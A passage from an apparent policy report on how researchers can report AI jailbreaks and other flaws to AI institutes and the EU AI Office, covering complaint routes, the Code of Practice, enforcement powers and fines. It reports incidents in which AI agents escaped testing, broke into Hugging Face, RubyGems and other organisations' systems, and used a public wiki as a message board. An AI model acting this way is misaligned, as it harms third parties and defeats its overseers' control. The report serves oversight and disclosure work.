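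The discovery and its publication led the institute to work with GitHub, where much of this took place, to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Anthropic said publicly that it was investigating and wanted to learn more from the institute. The institute also began building tighter limits on when agents could reach the internet, and live monitoring to block harmful behaviour.

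The institute partly caused the incident. Its researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and they had not told the models to stay offline. Anthropic could therefore discuss the incident as a problem of how to test models safely, which is easier than admitting it has ignored a flaw in a product. The institute still deserves credit for publishing findings that embarrassed it.

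### Trusted partners or dead ends

The best argument for sending reports to an institute is that companies do not fear it. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a national hub for AI incident reports and chose NIST as its likely home because NIST works closely with companies and does not punish them. They compared the hub to the confidential reporting system for American aviation, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Companies, researchers and the public could all submit reports and give their names only to the hub's staff. The staff could follow up on credible threats and alert other agencies, while trying to protect organisations that had come forward voluntarily.

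This would work well for a company reporting its own mistake, and for an employee who needs anonymity. But an outside researcher whose emails have gone unanswered wants somebody to put pressure on the company, and an institute that keeps the company's trust by staying quiet about its failings is badly placed to do that. Confidentiality can also prevent the researcher from finding out what happened to the report.

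Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, so even the cheapest version would use up CAISSI's entire budget. Developers may also become warier of CAISSI because it is now linked to enforcement, although it has no enforcement power itself. Kessler cited it as the source of the department's risk assessments when he defended the Fable letter, and told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework.

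The most serious technical findings, such as a jailbreak that produces credible instructions for a biological weapon, are still worth reporting to an institute. CAISI, the American institute, lists biology and chemical weapons among its areas of work and can consult the intelligence agencies. The British institute has more money and a better recent record of publishing what it finds.

In the running example, the researcher could write to both institutes, describe in general terms what the jailbreak unlocks, and offer the technique through a secure channel. It would be a mistake to wait for their replies before going to a coordinator, because CERT/CC tells reporters if it declines a case and CAISI has not promised to.

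## Who may complain to the European AI Office

An outside researcher has no formal right to complain to the European AI Office about a flaw in a general-purpose AI model. Anyone can use the Office's general complaints tool, but it does not cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of the companies that develop these models. Only downstream providers, which build their own AI systems on a model, may formally complain about a breach of those duties. Insiders can use a separate whistleblower tool, and a panel of scientists can send the Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

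| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? | What the reporter gets back | Deadline for the Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool (Article 85) | Anyone | Certain AI systems, but not Articles 53–55 | No | Reference number; notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit | None stated |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Downstream providers | Articles 53–55 | No | Reference number; notice if the complaint is ineligible | None stated |
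| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | Duties on models and on systems the Office supervises | Yes | Confirmation, updates and feedback | 7 working days to confirm receipt; 3 to 6 months for feedback |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel, by majority vote | EU-level risks from models | No | A decision to act or to close the alert | 2 weeks |

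### The general complaints tool

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is a product, such as a chatbot, built around a model. The general tool is for complaints about systems. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that the tool mainly covers systems from the same company or group that developed the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore covers most leading chatbots. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management.

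A complaint must also allege a breach that the tool covers. For example, someone could report a chatbot that hides that it is a machine. A jailbreak that unlocks weapons instructions raises the question of whether the developer properly assessed and reduced its model's risks. The duty to do so comes from Article 55, which applies only to models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission tells people not to use the general tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, even though the tool covers the jailbroken chatbot itself.

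Complainants must identify themselves and name the country where the incident occurred. With their consent, the Office may refer the complaint to a national authority.

### The channel for downstream providers

Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a downstream provider complains by emailing a signed form that explains why it qualifies and how the developer broke the rules. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, requires the complaint to give a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts and identify the provisions concerned.

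A jailbreak alone does not prove a breach, because a developer can conscientiously assess and reduce its model's risks and still not prevent every jailbreak. A complaint would be stronger if it showed that the developer had received a report of a serious, reproducible jailbreak and left it unfixed for months.

The definition of a downstream provider is fairly broad and includes organisations that offer an AI system under their own name, even free of charge. A university that runs a student help chatbot on the model might therefore qualify. Someone who builds a demonstration solely for research probably would not, because the Act exempts systems developed and used only for that purpose. It is unclear how the Commission would treat a researcher who released a token product to gain the right to complain.

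Downstream providers also have reasons not to use the channel. The trade news site PPC Land points out that a company must identify itself when it complains about its supplier. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the developer can read the file when it exercises its rights of defence.

### The whistleblower tool

The Office launched the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model developer, or to a company whose AI systems the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. Users can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

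The Office has committed to confirming receipt of a report within seven working days and saying within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It aims to report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. No other route offers an individual anything similar. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, gave the Office limited advice on the channel's policies.

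Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but not proof. AIWI notes that this protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law. An employee in California can use the AI Office's reporting tool but will not get the protection.

The directive also generally protects whistleblowers from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had good reason to think the report was necessary, which could help an outside tester who has signed an NDA. A researcher whom the developer hired to test a model probably has the necessary professional connection, but it is less clear whether joining a private bounty programme is enough. Anyone in that position would need legal advice before relying on the tool.

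### The scientific panel

The panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those criteria if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

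An alert needs votes from a simple majority of members, at least 31 of the 60. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to use its formal powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the Office can gain time by asking for more information. It can also do nothing, because under the Act the Commission "may", but need not, use its powers after an alert.

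Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, and the rules do not bar them from using an outsider's evidence. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names all the members, including Gleave of FAR.AI and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. A researcher could write to a member, taking the same precautions as when writing to an AI institute. That member would still have to persuade at least 30 colleagues, and the rules do not require anyone to tell the researcher what happened.

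The panel also has two less demanding options. A third of its members can authorise a request for the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse the request. If at least three members ask, the chair can request a hearing with outside experts. The Commission publishes who took part and what they concluded, so a hearing would suit a general problem with developers' safeguards better than a jailbreak that still works.

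The panel does not appear to have issued any qualified alerts yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions none. It describes the panel's main contribution since October as suggesting questions for the Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped control. The panel may have issued alerts without publishing them, because its transparency rules require publication of opinions and recommendations but do not specifically mention alerts.

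Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models between August 2025 and August 2026, before its full powers took effect. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that period.

### What an unaffiliated researcher can still do

A researcher without a formal right to complain can write to the Office. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution in one of the EU's treaty languages to an answer in that language. The Commission's code of good administrative behaviour, adopted in 2000, sets a target of 15 working days for replies. The answer might only thank the researcher for the information, but the Office could still act on the letter, because Article 89(1) lets it monitor developers without waiting for a complaint.

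A formal right to complain has limited value. It entitles a downstream provider to a reference number, and to a notice if its complaint is ineligible, but not to an investigation or a decision by a fixed date. A researcher without this right mainly lacks a designated place to send evidence and a clear record of having complained.

A researcher could give test results to a downstream provider, meaning a company that uses the model, and the provider could attach them to its complaint. The complaint should probably leave out the full technique at first, since the Commission may share the file with national authorities and outside experts.

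A complaint could also go to a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules in an EU country. The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 85 does not expressly limit such complaints to AI systems. The authority must take a complaint into account and can ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers. The institute acknowledges that this reading of Article 85 is untested.

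A national authority can ask the Commission to step in only when it needs help with its own tasks, and the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most chatbots made by model developers. Going through a national authority therefore looks more promising if the jailbreak also affects another company's product that the authority supervises, such as recruitment software built on the model.

Researchers can also get to know the Office's staff before they have anything urgent to report. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. Someone who has attended such a workshop may know whom to contact about a jailbreak, though the workshop itself is the wrong place to disclose one.

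### One jailbreak, three reporters

Suppose a developer has ignored a report of a universal jailbreak. On 1 March 2027, an academic, a start-up and an employee of the developer each report it to the AI Office.

The academic found the jailbreak through an ordinary paid account and has no product built on the model. The general tool excludes Article 55, so the academic emails the Office. Under the Commission's 15-day target, the Office should reply by 22 March, but it does not have to say in that reply whether it will investigate.

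The start-up sells a customer service assistant built on the model and finds that the jailbreak works on the assistant too. It files a complaint under Article 89(2), alleges a breach of Article 55 and attaches its test results. The Office gives it a reference number but no date for a decision. The start-up still depends on the developer and has to consider how the developer might react.

The employee works in the developer's Dublin office and has seen an internal record showing that a manager closed the original report without testing it. The employee submits this record anonymously through the whistleblower tool. The Office should confirm receipt by 10 March, say by 19 March whether it can handle the case, and give feedback around the start of June.

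Of the three, the employee has the best procedure and the best evidence, because the internal record shows that the company knew about the problem. The academic is probably the most likely to discover a new jailbreak but has the fewest procedural rights. The researchers who used poetry to get past the safeguards of nine developers' models would have been in the same position.

### Reasons for limiting who can complain

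The Future of Life Institute observes that downstream providers receive technical documentation from the developer and know the model better than the average person. This is a good reason to let them complain about missing documentation, but not to exclude researchers from complaining about jailbreaks, since some researchers specialise in finding flaws that customers miss.

A better argument for the restriction is that it limits the Office's workload. Complaints written with chatbots could overwhelm the Office and leave it less time for serious investigations. Automated submissions overwhelmed one of Google's bounty programs in the same way.

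A wider right to complain could also invite tactical complaints. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* warns that a company could use Article 85 against its competitors, because the article does not require complainants to show that they were harmed. Limiting complaints about models to downstream providers does not remove this problem, because a company can build a product on a rival's model while selling a model of its own.

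The restriction matters more because the Office relies heavily on what developers say about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Outside researchers already do some of that checking. If the Office accepted their complaints, it could manage the extra work by requiring reproducible evidence, which would screen out weak complaints more directly than a rule about who may complain.

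### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Future of Life Institute quotes the Commission as saying it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A researcher who writes to the Office about a signatory should therefore identify the commitment the company seems to have broken.

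Signatories of the Code must keep gathering information about a model's systemic risks after its release. The Code suggests ways to do this, including anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties, but does not require a company to answer everyone who reports a flaw. xAI had already signed the safety chapter when Barton-Cooper emailed it about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. xAI sent only an automated reply, which did not clearly break the Code, although ignoring credible evidence of a weapons risk might.

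The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must also allocate four responsibilities for managing systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks. If a report goes unanswered, the Office can use the framework to work out who should have dealt with it.

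**External evaluators.** Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for research on the model's risks, and publish the criteria for choosing them.

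The Code bars signatories from retaliating against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and respect certain limits, such as not deliberately misusing personal data. The company cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the systemic risk.

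Thirty business days is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45 days. But the exception could easily apply to a biological weapons jailbreak, and a student with an ordinary account may not count as an independent external evaluator. The private biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic have NDAs without a comparable time limit. If bounty participants count as independent external evaluators, those NDAs may be hard to reconcile with the Code.

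**Incident reports.** A signatory's first report to the AI Office is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories should look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and tell users and other outsiders how to report them.

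A jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone generally does not trigger these deadlines, and some real incidents may not either. Herbosch (2026), a member of the scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, but may not require developers to report future incidents.

### If the Commission does not act

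A researcher who gets no answer from the AI Office can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The service is free and open to EU citizens, residents and organisations registered in the EU. Complainants must first raise the problem with the AI Office, then complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts.

The Ombudsman is well suited to handle complaints that the Commission has not replied, because failing to answer a letter is a standard example of poor administration. The Ombudsman can recommend that the Commission reply or explain itself, but cannot order it to investigate a developer. EU citizens and residents can also request the Commission's documents on the matter, but it may withhold them to protect an investigation or commercial secrets.

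The EU courts offer a stronger remedy, but it is much harder to obtain. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission does not define its position within two months, the person has another two months to sue. For example, if the Commission receives the request on 1 March, it has until 1 May to define its position. If it does not, the person has until 1 July to sue.

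An academic who sued the Commission for failing to act would probably lose. Private applicants must generally show that the Commission failed to adopt a binding act that would be addressed to them or would affect them directly and individually. An order requiring a developer to fix its model would normally meet neither condition. The Commission may also choose whether to use its powers, and can usually defeat a claim of inaction by stating that it will not act.

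A start-up that had filed a complaint under Article 89(2) could at least argue that the Commission had to examine it. Under EU competition law, complainants can also obtain a formal rejection, which they can challenge in court. The AI Act sets out no equivalent procedure for complaints about models.

Someone who complained to a national authority would have to use that country's courts. Mondaq describes the AI Act's rights as more limited than those in other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Under that regulation, people can go to court if a data protection authority does not handle their complaint or update them within three months. Article 85 of the AI Act sets no such time limit.

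## When a provider does not answer the European Commission

The European Commission can fine a company that ignores its formal questions about a general-purpose AI model. It can also test the model or order the company to take it off the EU market. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

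The Commission's powers come mainly from Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to those articles. The procedure is in a separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission published a draft in March and adopted the final version on 20 July. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

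### From conversation to fine

| Step | Article | Main condition | Can the Commission fine a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | 91, 92, 93 | None | No |
| Request for information | 91 | The Commission needs the information to check compliance | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Yes, if the developer withholds access |
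| Order to reduce a systemic risk | 93 | An evaluation has raised serious concern | Yes |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | The step is necessary and appropriate | Yes |
| Fine | 101 | The developer has had a chance to respond to preliminary findings | Not applicable |

The Commission does not have to take every step. For example, it can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information, without testing the model.

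A structured dialogue is optional for both sides. The European Commission expected to intensify its existing compliance talks after August 2026, so many cases may never go beyond that stage. If a developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter without an order.

The Commission can next request information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. It can demand the documents that developers must keep about their models, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If a developer had ignored a report of a universal jailbreak, the Commission could ask for its risk assessment, its record of the report and the results of any tests that followed. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Act sets no standard deadline, and a developer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before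 the deadline passes.

If the company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the EU countries. Insufficiency is easy to show when the company sends nothing. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission can demand deep access for an evaluation, including source code, model weights and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, which would keep the developer from blocking the exact prompts the Commission had tried.

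The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, including members of the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months. A researcher who recently signed an agreement to join a private bounty programme may therefore be less likely to be appointed.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can next request measures from a developer. These requests are effectively orders, since the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can tell a developer to meet its obligations on documentation, copyright and EU representation without testing anything. But before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, for example by fixing a weapons jailbreak, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" at EU level.

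Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a model. These measures would work best on a hosted chatbot, because a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. If a developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A jailbreak that gave real help with chemical weapons might qualify. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the Act's own articles on information, evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim measures.

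Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Developers can see the Commission's file, with some restrictions. They have further procedural rights under Article 94, which Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists among the rules on model supervision.

The regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine but sets no deadline for finishing a particular case. For a continuing breach, the five years start only when the breach ends, so a developer that never answers a request probably cannot escape a fine by waiting. Each new request for information or invitation to a dialogue also restarts the five-year period, within an overall limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

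If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing the case without a fine. An outside researcher whose evidence started a case has no such right.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that the letters of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because elsewhere in the AI Act, a company may ignore a simple request.

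The July amendments added a rule for AI systems, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. The AI Office can ask for information about a system either by simple request, which the company does not have to answer, or by formal decision, which it does. In a simple request, the Office must tell the company that it has no duty to reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading.

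Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. The developer "shall supply the information requested". Under *Article 101* (European Commission), the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information". The Commission can therefore fine a company for ignoring an Article 91 request, whatever the request is called, without first adopting a formal decision. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also describes refusing an information request as enough for a fine on its own.

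If a company does not respond, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The Commission had earlier sent Microsoft a second, binding request under a different law.

A second request would also make a fine easier to defend in court. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn developers about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but does not expressly require a warning about fines for not replying. A company that ignored a letter called a "simple request" could argue that it was not negligent because it reasonably thought a reply was voluntary. It could hardly argue this after ignoring a second letter that stated the duty to reply.

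### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million.

For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, 3 percent is €600,000, so the higher limit of €15 million applies. That is three-quarters of a year's turnover. For a technology company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine is €9 billion, which is 600 times the start-up's but much easier for the company to survive.

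A fine for one late reply would probably be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account the company's commitments, including those in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine for ignoring a request is the same as for breaking the Act's safety rules. If it were much lower, some companies might withhold documents and pay the fine to hide a serious breach. They may still be tempted if they expect the Commission to punish silence more lightly than a dangerous flaw, but the Commission can still ask to test the model.

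### Daily penalties for AI systems

The Commission can impose a penalty on a company for each day that it fails to comply with a formal decision requesting information about an AI system (a product built on a model), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*. PPC Land puts the maximum at 5 percent of average daily turnover.

A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion has an average daily turnover of about €27.4 million, so the penalty could reach about €1.37 million a day. At that rate, it would take 219 days to add up to €300 million, the maximum one-off fine for ignoring a request about a model. The daily penalty is smaller at first, but the total grows with each day of delay, which gives the company a reason to answer sooner.

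The Commission has no comparably clear power for models. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount of a fine, and the implementing regulation includes time limits for such payments. But Article 101 does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose them, and it sets no rate.

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to the developer's model, so questions about that duty fall under Article 91. The Commission therefore could not necessarily use daily penalties over a weapons jailbreak of a chatbot, even though a chatbot is an AI system.

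The rules for systems are more useful for some other flaws. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general chatbot that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The safeguards must include measures "to correct observed or reported misuse".

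If a developer ignored a researcher's report of this flaw, it would therefore give the AI Office evidence that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. The researcher could use the Office's general complaints tool if the same company made the chatbot and the model. The Office could then issue a formal decision demanding answers and impose a financial penalty for each day the company refused.

### The first requests for information

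Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the August requests covered two subjects, the first being safety and security and the second copyright and transparency, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

They may not all have received the same questions. Euractiv's figure of more than 30 is for the copyright requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received safety questions, but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

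The Commission asked how developers protected their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they gave external evaluators, how they took outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitored the use of their models after release.

The question about outside recommendations is especially relevant to researchers whose reports have gone unanswered. A developer that routinely ignores such reports must either admit it or risk a fine from the Commission for an incomplete or misleading answer. A researcher who sends the AI Office a copy of an ignored report, with the date and the address used, lets the office check the developer's answer.

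Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many developers had published only a brief summary or none at all.

Taking part in informal talks seems to have spared some companies a formal request. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen cites a report by the news service Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies outside those talks. The Commission therefore first responded to silence by asking again, this time with legal force. This consequence is mild, but it leaves a company much less room to ignore the next letter.

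According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, full enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Until then, a researcher who finds a jailbreak in one of these models may get little help from the Commission's formal powers, and should check whether the flaw also affects a newer model.

### Questions about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

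Two incidents in the summer of 2026 drew the Commission's attention to how developers test their agents. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

It is unclear whether the two companies were among the recipients of the August requests. Neither replied immediately when Euractiv asked. In September the Commission would say only that it was in close contact with both, according to Cornelißen.

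On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report and quotes Virkkunen as saying that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and model monitoring. The August letters dealt with the same subjects, and the requests Euronews reported may have been those letters or a separate set.

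By 24 November, when Uuk summarised an article by Maximilian Henning in the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. These further questions suggest that the Commission still lacked information it wanted, but not that either company had refused to answer.

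The companies' own notices helped prompt the questions. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. OpenAI also filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident.

Regnier would not say when that incident report had arrived. The date matters because developers must report serious incidents without undue delay. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the public acknowledgement. If a developer notifies a regulator only when a story is about to come out, the regulator learns little that it could not soon read in the news.

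Journalists and outside researchers added to the pressure. On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's press briefing that day, Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

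The RubyGems findings cannot have caused the August requests, which came before these events. Euractiv's account of the interview with Virkkunen mentions the summer's publicised incidents and the companies' failure to answer copyright questions, but no complaint from an outside researcher. The AI Office may have received such complaints without mentioning them. The public evidence suggests that outsiders have so far influenced the Commission more by publishing their findings than by filing complaints.

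The Commission can miss incidents if it relies on companies' own notices. In October the scientific panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. A request for information helps only if the Commission knows enough to ask the right question, and outside researchers can supply that knowledge.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission has no power over incidents during internal testing. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies have placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The developer must still comply once it puts the model on the market, according to Recital 97, an explanatory passage quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose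 AI models* (2024).

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks lawmakers never imagined that agents would escape during tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service just because the agent escaped.

An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

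The comparison is a good argument for regulating such tests, but a weaker argument that current law already regulates them. A company that accidentally releases something has not necessarily placed it on the market. The Act's general exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which may help the Commission. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend the agent to attack Hugging Face.

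Anthropic could not rely on the exemption for unreleased models if its model had reached the EU market before it broke into the three organisations. The exemption also would not apply to most findings by outside researchers, who usually test products that anyone can buy.

The Commission may not need to win this argument to get answers. It can ask for any information it needs to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the market. An escape from a test environment is relevant evidence about a company's security and its ability to control its agents, even if the escape itself did not breach the Act. A company that considers a question out of scope would therefore be wise to explain its objection in writing. If it ignored the question and a court later sided with the Commission, it could be fined for not answering.

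The dispute matters more for the Commission's stronger powers. The Commission can probably justify asking about an unreleased model more easily than ordering changes to it or imposing a fine for what the model did.

### Calls for the Commission to go further

In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined the letter. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the risk has changed sharply in 2026 because the latest models can carry out dangerous cyberattacks and some systems have attacked European computer networks after their developers lost control of them.

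A credible threat of escalation would make companies take the first letter more seriously. Developers that expect nothing worse than more questions can answer slowly and vaguely with little consequence.

There are reasonable arguments for moving gradually. A fine based on a disputed reading of the Act could fail in court and make later cases harder. The Commission also benefits when developers report incidents promptly and speak openly in informal talks, and some might become more guarded if each disclosure led to an investigation.

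An evaluation of a model already on the EU market would avoid most of these problems. It would not depend on whether the Act covers internal testing, and it would let the AI Office check a developer's answers without accusing the developer of a breach. The law also requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, so postponing the evaluation delays any order to fix a dangerous jailbreak.

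## Other regulators that met silence from AI companies

The AI Office has had little time to build a record, but privacy and online-safety regulators have dealt with AI companies for longer. Their cases show what a government can achieve when a company does not cooperate. Microsoft withheld documents, DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, and Clearview AI defied a series of fines. X left its chatbot out of the risk reports that EU law requires. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

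### Microsoft's Bing

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On 14 March 2024 the European Commission asked eight of them how they handled the risks of generative AI. Out-Law's *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024) lists Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Google Search and Bing. The Commission gave them until 5 April to answer questions about elections and until 26 April to answer the rest.

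The European Commission suspected that Microsoft had not properly dealt with the risks of two Bing features, Copilot and Image Creator, such as false statements, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. It asked Microsoft for information, and Microsoft replied but left out some internal documents and data. On 17 May the Commission made its request legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). The announcement mentions no outside complaint.

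The new deadline was 27 May, ten days before voting began in the European Parliament elections. Missing it could have cost Microsoft up to 1 percent of its annual turnover, plus up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €200 billion, that is up to €2 billion, plus up to about €27 million a day.

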